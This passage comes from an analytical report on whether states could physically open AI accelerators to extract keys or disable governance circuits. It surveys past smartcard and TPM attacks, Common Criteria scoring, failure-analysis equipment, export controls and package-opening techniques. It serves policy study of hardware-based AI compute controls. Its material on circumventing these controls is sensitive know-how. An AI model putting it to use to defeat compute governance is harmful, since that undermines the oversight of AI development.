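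Christopher Tarnovsky, a former US Army computer-security specialist, carried out the best-documented invasive attack on a well-protected chip. In February 2010 he showed at a conference near Washington how he had broken an Infineon chip family that included the company's TPMs.

Some chips in that family had a high rating under Common Criteria, an international system in which approved laboratories evaluate security products. The sec-certs database lists a German certificate from January 2007 for several of them at AVA_VLA.4, then the top grade for resisting attackers. Wilson (2010), in *Researcher Cracks Security Of Widely Used Computer Chip*, names Tarnovsky's target as the SLE 66 CL PE. This closely matches the certified chips but doesn't prove that the exact model he attacked was certified.

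According to Route Fifty's *Engineer shows how to crack a 'secure' TPM chip* (2010), Tarnovsky bought chips in bulk for pennies each and photographed every layer as he stripped them down. He used the images to plan a route through an intact chip. Most of the chip's data was encrypted, but the processor's core had to receive its instructions unencrypted, so he aimed for the wires there. He bridged circuits in the shield mesh so he could make holes 3 micrometres wide without setting off the alarm, then put a needle on the wires underneath. He also had to avoid traps in the chip's software, and told the Associated Press, "This chip is mean, man" (Robertson, *Security chip that does encryption in PCs hacked*, 2010).

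The project took six months by most accounts and about nine by Wilson's. Tarnovsky estimated that the reverse engineering would cost about $200,000 commercially. He said that once he had worked out the technique, he could get into another chip in six or seven hours.

Infineon replied that it had known such attacks were possible and that the risk was manageable, because "you are just attacking one computer". That is a fair description of a TPM, which protects the keys of the PC it is in. But Tarnovsky said the method would work on the whole chip family, including chips in satellite-television equipment and in accessories for Microsoft's Xbox 360. A pirate who extracted the secrets from one accessory chip could make unlicensed controllers without opening another chip. The same attack on the same silicon might therefore affect one laptop or an entire product line.

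Six or seven hours per chip also counts against the fleet view. If accelerators were as easy to open, unlocking 10,000 of them would take 60,000 to 70,000 hours, or about 35 people working full time for a year. A state could afford that. Accelerators are probably much harder to open, but Tarnovsky's result shows how sharply the time per chip can fall after the first success.

### Attacks since 2010

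Breaking a typical smartcard has become cheaper in some respects. According to Anderson, commercial services in China reconstruct a chip's circuits for about 30 cents per logic gate, or about $30,000 for a typical smartcard. In 2016 Franck Courbon, Sergei Skorobogatov and Chris Woods used an electron microscope to read the stored contents of security chips almost without error. In 2018 Skorobogatov exposed a battery-powered chip inside a Vasco Digipass 270 login token, despite the alarm wires set in epoxy around the chip.

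Other attackers obtained keys without opening the chips. Documents from Edward Snowden indicated that GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, hacked the systems that the card maker Gemalto used to load keys into SIMs, and copied the keys of millions of them.

In 2024 Thomas Roche of NinjaLab, a French security company, recovered a private key from an Infineon security chip used in YubiKey 5 login devices by measuring the chip's electromagnetic emissions while it signed messages. The equipment cost roughly €11,000. The weakness was in Infineon's cryptographic software, and evaluators had missed it for 14 years, through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest level. The attack was not invasive, but it is probably the clearest recent evidence that certified chips can have unnoticed weaknesses that are cheap to exploit.

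### How evaluators score an attack

To certify a smartcard under Common Criteria, evaluators look for the easiest attack and estimate how much effort it would take, so a certificate doesn't mean that nobody can break the card. The current European rules are in *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), published by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

Evaluators score five main factors: time, expertise, knowledge of the target, number of sample chips, and equipment. They score each factor once for finding the attack and once for repeating it on another chip, assuming that a different attacker repeats it from written instructions. They also add points if finding the attack required special test chips with some protections switched off or with known secrets inside. The top level requires every attack on the chip to total at least 31 points. Slides from GlobalPlatform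 (2026), an industry standards body, show that this threshold was still in use this May.

Suppose a small team buys copies of a security chip on the open market and spends three months working out how to reach the wires that carry its key, ruining 60 chips in the process. The team needs an expert and a high-end focused ion beam machine, which costs more than €200,000. Another expert with the same type of machine can then follow the team's notes and extract the key from a new chip in a day.

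| Factor | The hypothetical attack | Points for finding it | Points for repeating it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Three months, then one day | 5 | 3 |
| Expertise | One expert each time | 5 | 4 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public information only | 0 | 0 |
| Samples | 60 chips, then fewer than 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Equipment | High-end ion beam | 5 | 6 |
| Special test chips | None | 0 | Not applicable |
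| **Total** | **30** | **17** | **13** |

The chip fails the top level by one point. If the team had ruined 110 chips instead of 60, it would have passed.

ENISA's general rule is that evaluators give no points for repeating an attack when every chip contains the same key, because the instructions for repeating it can include the key. The score then drops from 30 to 17, near the bottom of the scale, although the laboratory work is the same. Even an attack that required more than four months, experts in several fields, over 100 ruined chips and several kinds of rare equipment would score only 23, or 25 with extra credit for a difficult package. It would reach 31 only if it also required confidential information or special test chips, or if the evaluators judged it impractical.

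The scale also doesn't go high enough to rate what a state laboratory could do. An attack that takes three years may get no more points for time than one that takes five months. Evaluators treat an attack as impractical if finding it would use up more than 2,000 samples, and the limit is lower for products with short production runs. At $30,000 each, 2,000 H100s would cost $60 million, which a state might well pay to unlock a large fleet. Evaluators rarely spend more than three months attacking a chip, so they must estimate the difficulty of any attack that would take longer.

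Tarnovsky's attack would score roughly 31 today, depending on how many chips he ruined and how many kinds of expensive equipment he needed. The Infineon chips may therefore have deserved their certificate. A chip can earn the top rating even if one expert can break it in six months with access to an ion beam.

### Two patterns and their exceptions

The first pattern is that small teams broke certified chips within months. Tarnovsky's case fits this well. Kuhn's three months with the Dallas chip fit less well, because a signals agency had praised the chip but not certified it. Many of the pay-television cards also fit less well, because they had little physical protection when pirates first attacked them. Experts did expect attacks to take about this long, though. Lecture slides in University of Cambridge's *Tamper resistance and hardware security* (2010) put the attack time for smartcards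 at weeks to months.

Some products held out much longer. The IBM 4758, a cryptographic processor inside a tamper-sensing enclosure, had the top FIPS 140 rating. Anderson and his students worked hard to break it between 2000 and 2005, and found a way in through its banking software but never through its hardware. Sony's PlayStation 2, released in 2000, used cryptographic checks to reject unlicensed accessories, and rival manufacturers needed several years and millions of dollars to catch up.

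The pattern holds mainly for single chips that cost a few dollars and have to fit in a card. It is weaker evidence about a large, expensive enclosure with its own battery and alarms, such as IBM's. The guarantee processor that Petrie and colleagues propose would sit in an enclosure more like IBM's.

The second pattern is that a break did more widespread damage when chips shared a secret than when each had its own. Pay-television and bank cards are the best comparison because they used similar chips. Breaking one pay-television card could let counterfeiters supply a whole continent, whereas breaking one bank card only lets a thief steal from one account. Kömmerling and Kuhn drew this distinction in 1999. They thought that banking mainly needed evidence of tampering, since a bank can cancel a stolen key, while pay-television needed real resistance to tampering because the whole system collapses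 after a few breaks.

Giving each device its own key has not always limited the damage. Each SIM has its own key, but millions of keys leaked at once because Gemalto had handled them all in one place. Each Dallas chip also had its own key, but Kuhn's attack was so cheap that this hardly mattered, and some of the pay-television systems he broke probably stored shared secrets behind those individual keys. Roche's method recovers only one device's key at a time, but it works on any device with the same flawed software.

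Separate keys therefore protect a fleet only if nobody can steal a central list of them and the attack stays expensive on every chip. A state laboratory could undermine the second condition. Banks also benefit from customers who report stolen cards, but a state that opens its own accelerators will not report anything, so a regulator would have to discover the break before it could cancel the key.

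### Gaps in the public record

The chips in these cases were much smaller than an accelerator and made with older technology. Smartcards in 1999 had features of 0.5 to 1 micrometre and two metal layers. *Deconstructing a 'Secure' Processor* (Tarnovsky, 2010) describes chips of its time as having features under 220 nm and at least four metal layers. According to Anderson, most smartcards in 2019 still used a roughly 90 nm process. A smartcard die also has less than a thirtieth of the H100's area and much coarser wiring.

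The record contains too few attacks on large chips to show whether accelerators are safer than smartcards. An accelerator's smaller wires are harder to reach, and its billions of transistors make it harder to find the right ones. But smartcard designers have had thirty years of attacks to learn from, and pirates forced them to add sensors and meshes. Accelerator designers have mostly worried about speed, so a large chip with neglected security could be easier to break than a small one with good security.

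States seldom publish their successes. The Gemalto theft is public only because somebody leaked documents about it. When Anderson and Kuhn circulated a draft of their 1996 paper, a senior official at a military agency confirmed that nobody can keep a chip's contents from a capable, motivated opponent. Designers can "at most" impose cost and delay, the official said. This is a single anonymous remark from thirty years ago, but the official was presumably in a better position to know than the academics.

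Anderson and Kuhn knew of only two kinds of device designed to withstand a well-funded organisation with unsupervised access, and both came from nuclear arms control. One was a seismic sensor for verifying a test ban. Engineers put it in a steel tube at the bottom of a drill hole and filled the hole with concrete, so that the sensor would probably detect anyone digging towards it. Inspectors could also visit without warning. These were strong measures for detecting tampering, but a data centre could hardly copy them.

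Failed attacks are also missing from the record. Researchers present successful attacks at conferences but usually publish nothing when they give up on a chip after two years. Anderson's account of the IBM 4758 is an exception. Without knowing how many attempts failed, nobody can work out what share of certified chips would survive a serious attack, and the published cases almost certainly make success look more common than it is.

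The biggest gap in this evidence, when applied to a fleet of chips, is that none of these attackers had to break thousands of well-protected chips one at a time. The pirates copied a shared secret or found an easier method. Tarnovsky could open another chip in an afternoon but had no reason to open ten thousand.

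## Who has the equipment and the people

The attackers in the published cases were mostly individuals, students and small firms, and the chips they attacked had coarse wiring. The finest wires in an AI accelerator repeat about every 30 nm, so a laboratory attacking one needs much better machines than those attackers had. These machines are sold openly because the chip industry needs them.

A new chip rarely works perfectly at the first attempt, so engineers use failure analysis to find out why. They may have to find one bad connection among billions, so they open the package, watch the circuits run, and eventually cut down to the fault and photograph it. If they suspect a design mistake, they can rewire a finished sample to see whether that fixes it, which takes days instead of the months needed for a new production run. Rambus, which sells anti-tamper technology, argues that nobody can bring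 a leading-edge chip with 10 billion transistors to market without the best failure-analysis equipment, and that state-funded attackers will have access to the same equipment. Rambus profits when chip designers worry about such attacks, but its account of the industry is hard to dispute. It thinks most companies that have built a chip in the past 30 years have probably used an ion beam on one.

Small wires give less protection than one might expect, because each new process node needs tools that can debug it, and those tools come on the market at about the same time as the chips. A manufacturer's analysts still have a big advantage over an attacker with an identical machine, because they have the design files. They can look up a wire's location and send the machine there, while the attacker first has to work out where the wire is.

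### What the tools do and what they cost

Toolmakers usually quote prices privately, so the figures in this table are only rough orders of magnitude.

| Tool | What it does | Rough price | Some makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning electron microscope | Photographs wires and transistors | $100,000 to over $1 million | Thermo Fisher (US), Zeiss and Raith (Germany), Hitachi and JEOL (Japan) |
| Focused ion beam | Cuts and joins wires | $500,000 to several million | Thermo Fisher, Zeiss, Hitachi |
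| Laser-scanning and emission microscopes | Observe working transistors through the back of the chip | $1 million to several million | Hamamatsu (Japan), Thermo Fisher |
| Nanoprobing station | Touches needles to single transistors | Several hundred thousand to over $1 million | Thermo Fisher, Kleindiek (Germany) |

A scanning electron microscope sweeps a beam of electrons over a surface and measures the electrons that come back. Optical microscopes resolve features down to about 200 nm, according to Vijayakumar, Patil and colleagues (2017), in *Physical Design Obfuscation of Hardware*, and electron microscopes are used for smaller ones. Copying a whole chip is difficult because of the area to be imaged. At 5 nm per pixel, a single layer of an 800 mm² die needs about 160,000 images of 200 million pixels each, and an ordinary electron microscope does not measure its position accurately enough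 to line them all up.

Raith sells a machine for photographing chips, which U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *The tariff classification of the CHIPSCANNER 150 Two-HS from Germany* (2025) describes as a 1.7-tonne electron microscope intended partly for reverse engineering. It uses lasers to track its position to 1 nm. If its 50 MHz scan electronics allow 50 million pixels a second, photographing one layer of the die would take at least a week, and a dozen or so layers about three months. One machine could therefore photograph a design in a reasonable time if the samples were good enough.

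A focused ion beam uses much heavier particles than an electron beam, and they knock atoms off the surface. It can also deposit new metal when a suitable gas is in the chamber. Many laboratories have a general-purpose machine that cuts thin slices for other microscopes. Editing circuits on recent chips calls for a more specialised machine, such as the Centrios HX. Thermo Fisher launched it in February 2022 for leading-edge devices (Forman, 2022, *Thermo Scientific Centrios HX offers precise circuit edit solution for fast prototyping*).

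Laser-scanning and emission microscopes rely on silicon being transparent to infrared light. An emission microscope detects the faint glow of transistors as they switch, while a laser-scanning microscope shines a beam into the chip and measures how the reflection changes with the voltage. A nanoprobing station's probes have to touch bare metal, so its operator usually works on a chip that colleagues have already partly taken apart. The station is therefore good for studying how a transistor behaves but much less useful for observing a running processor.

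### What a university can rent

Shared university facilities typically rent out electron microscopes for between tens of dollars and $200 an hour, and ion beams for somewhat more. Commercial laboratories charge several hundred dollars an hour for circuit editing, including an operator. Arizona State University's *Semiconductor Device Processing* lists a microscope that magnifies up to 300,000 times and accepts samples 300 mm across, the width of a standard silicon wafer. Vijayakumar and colleagues wrote in 2017 that electron microscopes and ion beams had become much more accessible over the previous decade, as more research laboratories acquired them and prices fell for new and used machines.

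Some analysis can be bought without owning the equipment. Vijayakumar and colleagues give $16,000 as the price of a commercial report on the estimated design rules of Intel's 22 nm process. Learning the design rules is the easiest of the six goals they rank, and the hardest is recovering a layout complete enough to manufacture the chip again.

The newest circuit-editing and optical machines are mostly in the laboratories of leading chip makers, their suppliers and a few service companies. Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 187 papers on hardware reverse engineering and found a widening gap between the chips that academics study and modern process nodes. They attribute the gap to the extreme need for skilled people and for preparation and imaging equipment worth millions of dollars, and say that practical use is therefore concentrated in national security and supply-chain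 checks. Public research therefore probably understates what a state laboratory can do, and it gives little idea by how much.

### State programmes on the record

The best evidence about a state programme comes from documents that Edward Snowden leaked. The Intercept (2015) reported that researchers from Sandia National Laboratories, a US government nuclear-weapons laboratory, had presented work on Apple's processors at a secret annual conference that the CIA sponsored. They wanted to extract the Group ID, a key that Apple builds into every processor of one model and uses to encrypt system software. The iPhone 4, the iPod touch and the first iPad all contained Apple's A4 processor, so they had the same Group ID. Anyone who extracted it from one device could decrypt the start-up firmware of all three products and search it for weaknesses.

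The 2011 conference had two talks on getting this key. One proposed measuring the processor's power use and electromagnetic emissions. The other was about physical extraction, and EFF's *20150310-Intercept-TCB Jamboree and Apple Vulnerability Targeting (Collection)* (2015) includes a file titled "Secure Key Extraction By Physical De Processing". The Intercept found nothing in the documents to show whether either method worked. In 2012 Sandia's researchers gave a talk on the next processor, the A5, but this time the organisers circulated no abstract.

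These documents show that 15 years ago a US government laboratory was trying to physically extract keys from a then-current commercial processor. They also give rare staffing figures for a broader project to defeat commercial security products, which had $35 million and more than 200 people in 2012. Its managers planned new capabilities against 50 products by the end of 2013. The budget comes to at most $175,000 a person, which would barely cover salaries and overheads for American specialists, so either most of the money went on people or another budget paid for the expensive machines.

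European police forces have publicly reported some success. EXFILES, an EU-funded project that ran from 2020 to 2023, brought together 14 police agencies, companies and research centres to get evidence out of encrypted phones. According to CORDIS's *Extract Forensic Information for LEAs from Encrypted SmartPhones*, the partners found the fuses in two phone chips, exposed them and used AI-based methods to read their states. From these they derived the encryption keys of one phone. They also altered single fuses and copied the permanent start-up code from three processors. CORDIS describes the recent phone chips as having a very small process node but does not name them. The most advanced results are classified, so the partners could not publish them.

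*The EXFILES project makes it possible to retrieve information* (IMB-CNM, 2024) reports that data had been retrieved from about 400 phones in real criminal cases by January 2024. IMB-CNM, the Barcelona institute that did some of the reverse engineering, gives most of the credit to combining software with side-channel measurements and deliberately induced faults, so the figure is not a count of invasive attacks. The invasive work probably mattered more for understanding a phone model than for opening each phone. The same pattern appeared in pay television, and it counts against the fleet view.

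Less is publicly known about other state laboratories. The US Defense Department has facilities that inspect chips for counterfeits and tampering, and the intelligence agencies' research arm has funded work on faster chip imaging through its RAVEN programme. A laboratory that can check a chip for a hidden circuit has most of what it needs to find a governance circuit.

### China's laboratories and toolmakers

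China has had a commercial chip-analysis industry for years, including the services whose price Anderson put at 30 cents per logic gate. Cellixsoft in Beijing reconstructs circuits for customers and sells software to do it. WinTech Nano in Suzhou does failure analysis for chip companies. SMIC, China's largest foundry, has made phone chips in a 7 nm-class process and could hardly have done so without good in-house failure analysis.

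China also makes some of the tools. CIQTEK in Hefei sells electron microscopes and an instrument that combines an electron beam with an ion beam. It is unclear how close these come to the best foreign machines, especially for circuit editing, which is harder than imaging. Chinese buyers have had foreign options too. On its Chinese website, Thermo Fisher Scientific advertises its Helios 5 instruments, which combine both beams, and a microscope that resolves detail finer than a nanometre. The advertisements don't prove that any Chinese buyer, let alone a state laboratory, bought these machines, but it would be surprising if China had no modern machines of this kind.

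### Export controls

Since 6 September 2024, the United States has required a licence to export certain electron microscopes (classified as 3B903) to any country, unless an exception applies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024) explains that such microscopes can help someone reverse-engineer a chip and recover its design. A second entry, 3D907, covers software that aligns microscope images of a chip's layers and converts them into a layout or netlist. Officials presume they will refuse licences for exports to countries in two groups that include China and Russia. Exports to countries with equivalent controls can qualify for an exception.

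The microscope entry is narrow. As published in 2024, it applies only to a machine that has all seven listed features:

- it places the sample to within 30 nm;
- it measures the stage's position by laser;
- it calibrates positions within each image against the laser measurement;
- it collects and stores images of more than 200 million pixels;
- neighbouring images overlap by less than 5%;
- it stitches images together to within 50 nm;
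- it accelerates electrons through more than 21,000 volts.

This description closely fits a machine like Raith's. The entry excludes microscopes that lack any one of the listed features. It also excludes those that accept the standard carriers factories use to move wafers, presumably because chip makers everywhere need such microscopes for production. Someone could still photograph a chip with an uncontrolled microscope, but would find it harder to combine the images.

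None of the 18 entries that the September 2024 rule created covers ion beams for circuit editing or laser-scanning microscopes for failure analysis, though other rules may still block a sale, for instance to a buyer on a US blacklist. The September controls target the copying of designs. They do much less to stop a laboratory from reading a key or cutting a governance circuit out of a chip, which are the attacks that the any-chip and fleet views are about.

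A US rule cannot by itself stop a German company from exporting a German machine with little American content, so the allies' rules matter. The EU added specialised electron microscopes to its dual-use list as 3B503, according to Mondaq's *European Commission Revises Dual-Use List* (2025), which also reported that Britain planned a similar update for December 2025. The EU list took effect on 15 November 2025, according to the University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025*. A further revision came into force on 20 November 2026, and AEB's *Check your material master* mentions additions to the entry for chip-manufacturing equipment. The American and European lists therefore did not match for at least a year, although individual European governments could impose their own controls.

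The software control looks even weaker. Vijayakumar and colleagues mention Degate, an open-source program that helps with reverse engineering, and licensing rules can't withdraw a program that is already on the internet. Chinese firms also write their own reverse-engineering software. The controls also affect employees, because US law treats showing controlled software to a foreign employee as an export. Software under 3D907 is exempt from this rule unless the employee's latest citizenship or permanent residency is in one of the restricted countries, and staff already employed when the rule took effect can generally keep their access (Arnold & Porter, 2024).

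### Whether machines or people run out first

A state trying to break its first chip is probably limited more by people than by equipment. It can buy a machine for a few million dollars, or use one that a domestic chip maker already has. It is harder to assemble a team that can prepare samples without ruining them, recognise an unfamiliar circuit and exploit what it finds. Erwin van Eijk, who heads the digital division of the Dutch forensic institute, said in the Netherlands Forensic Institute's *European project EXFILES hacks the latest cryptophones* (2023) that people tend to specialise in either hardware or software, and that the breakthroughs came from bringing the two groups together. Karadağ and colleagues point out that hardware reverse engineering lacks the large hobbyist community that software reverse engineering has, so a government has few self-taught experts to recruit and must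 train many of its own. Still, the American project had more than 200 people in 2012, so a large state seems able to build a big enough team if it makes this a priority.

Unlocking a fleet is different because the work must be repeated on every chip, so machine time matters. Suppose each chip needs a full day on a $5 million circuit-editing machine. To unlock 10,000 chips in a year, a state would need about 27 machines running day and night. These would cost about $135 million and need perhaps 130 operators working in shifts. The state might well pay that for accelerators worth $300 million, particularly as it could reuse the machines. If each chip takes a week, the state would need about 190 machines costing $950 million, and would do better to buy more chips. A large order would also be hard to hide from the few companies that make these machines.

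This evidence is enough to support the any-chip view. At least one large state had a suitable programme long ago, police laboratories have since done invasive work on modern phone chips, and China has the industry to support a laboratory of its own. The evidence also gives a little support to the foundry view, since any state that can make advanced chips must already have people who can take them apart. It is inconclusive on the fleet view because nobody publishes how many leading-edge circuit-editing machines each country has or how many chips one machine can process in a week.

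The toolmakers could largely answer the first of these questions from their sales records. To answer the second, a friendly government could give its own laboratory 50 identical chips from a recent process node, time the work on each, and count how many the laboratory destroys.

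## Can the package be opened with the chip still working?

How much damage a laboratory can tolerate when opening a chip depends on its goal. It can photograph a design by taking apart a few dead chips. Reading signals with needles or light requires a chip that still runs after opening, though perhaps only for an afternoon. Disabling a governance circuit requires a chip that can go back into a server and run at full power for years. Laboratories routinely take chips apart for photography, but there is much less public evidence that anyone can open a large accelerator and return it to service.

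### Taking a chip apart for photographs

Most chips come in plastic, which laboratories usually dissolve with acid. If several dies share a metal lid, a laboratory can mill the lid off, according to Karadağ and colleagues. It then often destroys one sample by cutting straight down through all the layers. The cut edge shows how thick each layer is and what it is made of, which helps the laboratory plan how to remove the layers from its other samples.

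Removing the layers one by one is called delayering. Wet etching dissolves a layer in a liquid, but the liquid can also eat sideways and undercut the wires. Mechanical polishing grinds the surface away. Ion milling is slower but easier to control. Laboratories often combine these methods. At a failure-analysis conference in November 2025, a panel favoured combining polishing with plasma or gas etching to keep samples flat, according to Electronic Device Failure Analysis' *ISTFA 2025 Sample Prep User Group* (2026). The panel also worried that laser delayering was inconsistent and could damage the sample.

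A wide chip with thin layers is hard to polish flat. According to ASM International, the materials society behind the conference, even a slight tilt makes the polisher take off a wedge and expose several layers at once. The H100's die is about 28 mm across, and the thinnest wiring layers on such a chip are perhaps 50 nm thick. Removing one of them evenly is like taking 5 cm of soil off a field 28 km wide without digging into the layer below.

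Large packages also bend, so a tool that cuts to one depth everywhere will go too deep in some places. *Adaptive Milling Guided by a 3D Digital Twin for Large-Area Deprocessing* (2026) describes a system that keeps photographing the surface and adjusts how much it removes at each point. The system exposed one level of solder bumps evenly across about 2,500 mm², three times the area of the H100's die. All seven authors work at Nvidia, according to ASM International's *Sample Preparation and Device De-processing* (2026). Solder bumps are much larger than the lowest wires, so this result doesn't show that the system could clear a 50 nm layer over the same area.

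The operator also has to know when to stop. Operators usually remove a little material, examine the chip under a microscope and repeat. This is slow, and machines are starting to do it instead. *Automated Workflow for High-Precision Delayering and Failure Analysis in 7nm Programmable Logic* (2026) reports a system that tells the layers of wires from the layers of vertical plugs between them while the ion beam is running.

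Laboratories still lose samples. Stopping too early leaves residue that hides the wires, and stopping too late destroys them. *Hardware Reverse Engineering* (Fyrbiak, Strauß and colleagues, 2019) states that a single scratch from a speck of dust can ruin a sample. The risk compounds with each layer, so a laboratory with a 95% chance of removing each of 15 layers cleanly would get through all 15 on fewer than half its samples.

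None of this would stop a state, because it doesn't need one perfect sample. It can photograph the upper layers on one chip and the lower layers on another, or clear only the small region it cares about. Fifty ruined H100s would cost about $1.5 million, so getting through the packaging is a minor expense for a laboratory that only wants pictures. The public record for recent chips is thin, however. Of the 40 papers on chip reverse engineering for which Karadağ and colleagues could establish the process node, only four dealt with FinFETs, the type of transistor in the H100.

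### Opening the back of a working chip

Flip-chip mounting helps an attacker who needs to keep the chip working. It has no thin bond wires to preserve, and the side facing up is plain silicon, which Fyrbiak and colleagues say is usually thick enough to withstand careful opening. The attacker can leave the chip in its package, connected to its power supply, and remove silicon from above.

Failure analysts routinely open packages with the chip still working because they need to reach the circuits in their own flip-chips. *Flip-Chip and Backside Techniques* (2019), a conference tutorial, covers both thinning the whole die and milling a small hole above the circuit of interest. Milling a hole half a millimetre square removes about 3,000 times less silicon than thinning an entire H100 die and leaves the rest of the die stiff, but the analyst needs to know where the circuit is.

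How much silicon must be removed depends on the next step. Infrared light can pass through a fairly thick die, but the latest optical techniques need the die thinned to single-digit micrometres, according to Electronic Device Failure Analysis (2024). An ion beam cutting a wire from behind has to get almost to the transistors. The die becomes fragile long before that. A plate's stiffness varies with the cube of its thickness, so a free-standing die thinned from 750 to 50 micrometres would be more than 3,000 times easier to bend.

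To avoid cutting into the circuits, analysts measure the remaining silicon, polish, and measure again. ASM International reported that participants at a 2021 session recommended checking chips beforehand, for example with thermal data, to be confident that they would survive. One participant warned that a particular thinning method could erase a chip's memory, so an attacker who used it might lose the data they had opened the chip to read.

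The device also has to keep its electrical connections. *High Precision Selective Backside Decapsulation Technique* (2025), from the chip maker onsemi, describes a package in which the metal plate under the dies was also the ground connection. The engineers had to expose one die from the back without cutting that connection, or the device would have stopped working.

Chips can survive extreme thinning. The contents of ASM International's *50th International Symposium for Testing and Failure Analysis* (2024) include a polishing method by Norbert Herfurth and colleagues that stops at the insulating trenches between the transistors, "with full circuit functionality". At that depth, almost all the silicon is gone. The contents of ASM International's *51st International Symposium for Testing and Failure Analysis* (2025) list a study that used laser probing on opened chips to measure brief dips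 in supply voltage, which occur only while a chip is running.

Survival rates are much harder to find. In *Low Cost CNC Back Side Sample Preparation for FIB Analysis*, a team used a fairly cheap computer-controlled mill to prepare seven chips for an ion beam, and all seven worked afterwards. This is encouraging for attackers with small budgets, but the result is statistically compatible with a true survival rate of only 65%. None of the seven chips was an accelerator, and the count probably leaves out any chips that the team ruined while developing the method.

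### What a large accelerator adds

A 2.5D package contains silicon, metal, solder and plastic, which expand by different amounts when heated. Manufacturers join these materials at high temperature, so cooling leaves the package stressed and bent. *Floorplet* (2023), a paper on arranging dies in such packages, gives a formula in which the bending is proportional to the temperature change and the mismatch in expansion. In a wide package, the bending also grows roughly with the square of the distance from the centre, so doubling the width makes the edges bend about four times as far. The bending can crack both the dies and the base beneath them.

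Opening the package changes these forces because an attacker removes the lid and thins the die. The lid and the die's thickness help hold everything flat. In *Decapsulation of 3D multi-die stacked package*, Kor, Liu and colleagues (2020) found that packages warped and dies cracked while they were exposing large, thin dies in a stack. Engineers have been working on remedies, including a technique that uses heat to flatten packages during thinning, aimed at dies that fill most of their package (IEEE proceedings, 2024). At the 2025 sample-preparation session, analysts also discussed deliberately separating layers slightly so that the area of interest could relax.

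The closest published test on an AI chip used Nvidia's P100, a 2.5D accelerator from 2016. In *Physical Security Assessment of Advanced Packaging Structures*, Biswas, Varshney and colleagues used a narrow jet of plasma to remove the plastic around the dies, including in the gap between the processor and the memory. This exposed the interposer below, and they reported no damage. They could not fully expose the tiny solder joints under the dies because the space was too narrow for the plasma to enter.

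Biswas and colleagues argue that the chip's function and data survive because their plasma does not bombard it with ions. This is plausible, but their evidence is microscope images of clean surfaces, which don't prove that a processor still works. They also removed plastic but did not thin the processor, and thinning is probably the riskier step. *Advanced Package Sample Preparation Leveraging Precision CNC-based Milling* (Sanchez, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes work by Nvidia engineers and the same equipment maker on opening advanced packages. Nvidia very likely knows far more about how often chips survive than it has published.

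Newer accelerators are bigger. Nvidia's B100 has two dies, each about as large as a lithography machine can print in one exposure, according to Electronic Design's *Seeing the Unseen in 3D-Stacked Semiconductors*. An attacker who wants only the root of trust may not have to thin both dies, but the whole package still has to keep working.

Cooling is the other difficulty. The B200 draws 1,200 watts across two dies, or roughly 600 watts per die. Warming an 800 mm² die of normal thickness by one degree Celsius takes only about one joule. Without a cooler, the die would start heating up by about 600°C per second at full power, so it would shut down or burn out almost immediately. A thinned die would heat up even faster and would be worse at spreading heat sideways from its hottest spots.

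However, an attacker who wants to watch the chip check its firmware or use its private key doesn't need to run it at full power. The arithmetic circuits that produce most of the heat can sit idle, and the chip might then draw tens of watts. Failure analysts have long cooled running processors with liquid, or through transparent diamond windows that let them observe the circuits at the same time. So the chip's full-power draw of 1,200 watts should make probing inconvenient but not prevent it.

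An edited chip that goes back to training AI models has to get rid of the heat that training produces. Its owner has to refit a cooler that presses firmly on the silicon without cracking it, and the chip then has to survive months of heating and cooling. A small hole above the governance circuit would probably cause much less trouble than thinning the whole die, because the root of trust produces little heat and the silicon over the hot arithmetic circuits would stay thick. Nobody seems to have published a test of this on an accelerator.

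The attacker would benefit from leaving the chip on its circuit board throughout. Engineers can remove a chip, replace its solder balls and test it again. A Samsung engineer described doing so in five steps in ASM International's *ISTFA 2022 Sample Prep User Group*, but that chip was small, and an accelerator has far more connections that could be damaged.

### When another die is in the way

A 2.5D package leaves the back of the processor accessible, but some newer designs stack one processor die on top of another. If the root of trust is in the lower die, an attacker working from above reaches the upper die first. Removing the upper die would probably stop the lower one from working, because the two exchange power and signals.

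The joints between stacked dies are also getting harder to work with. Hybrid bonding joins the copper contacts of two dies directly, without solder, and leaves no gap for a tool to enter. Kottur, Takia and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 100 people in and around the chip industry for *Failure Analysis in Transition*. When asked which new structure was hardest to analyse, 54% chose hybrid bonding and 14% chose back-side power delivery, in which manufacturers put power wiring on the face that used to be plain silicon. The wiring on that face removes much of the advantage that flip-chip mounting gave the attacker.

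These respondents are mostly looking for tiny manufacturing defects, though, and a crack made during preparation can ruin their evidence even if the chip still works, whereas an attacker only needs the chip to work. But the analysts often have the design files and the manufacturer's help. If they find stacked chips this difficult, a state laboratory probably will too, at least for its first few dozen samples.

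Their tools are also improving. Engineers from Intel and the equipment maker JIACO reported in *Microwave Induced Plasma Etching for Selective Organic and Silicon Deprocessing* (2026) that they could remove both packaging material and bulk silicon while preserving the delicate copper and insulation underneath. Stacking may therefore protect a chip for several years, but relying on it for the whole life of a treaty would be unwise.

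### A barrier or a cost

For an attacker who needs only one working chip, packaging almost certainly adds expense without preventing the attack. Even if only one in 20 accelerators survived opening, all 20 would cost about $600,000 at the H100's price. That expense would be negligible for a state if the surviving chip yielded a key shared by every chip of that model.

Whether heavy losses protect a fleet depends on what the chips can do while they are locked. Suppose a state has 10,000 H100s whose licences have expired, and opening them kills 30%. The state ends up with 7,000 working accelerators instead of none. The 3,000 dead ones were already useless to it, so their $90 million purchase price is no reason to stop. Losses deter the state only if the chips still do valuable work under the rules, because it then gives up that work whenever it ruins one. If an off-switch has completely disabled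 the chips, the fleet is protected only by the labour and machine time needed per chip, or by losses close to 100%.

A trial on 50 recent accelerators could measure both. The laboratory could thin the whole die on 25 chips and a small area on the other 25, timing the work and not probing or editing anything. Because a chip might fail only after weeks of use, it would then refit the coolers and run the chips at full power for three months next to 50 unopened ones, recording failures and any loss of speed. If all 25 chips in one group survived, the true survival rate for that method would very probably be above 85%. A university could try a first version on second-hand P100s, which are cheap, although a good result on those would be weak evidence about the latest stacked designs.

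## Can probes read the wires inside, and do shield meshes stop them?

Once a laboratory has a chip that is open and still running, the most direct way to learn a secret is to touch the wire that carries it with a fine needle, which is called microprobing. This worked well on early smartcards, whose wires were wide, and smartcard makers responded with the shield mesh, a layer of monitored wires over the circuits. An accelerator designer could use the same defence, but it would probably protect the wrong side of the chip.

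### Why attackers go for the bus

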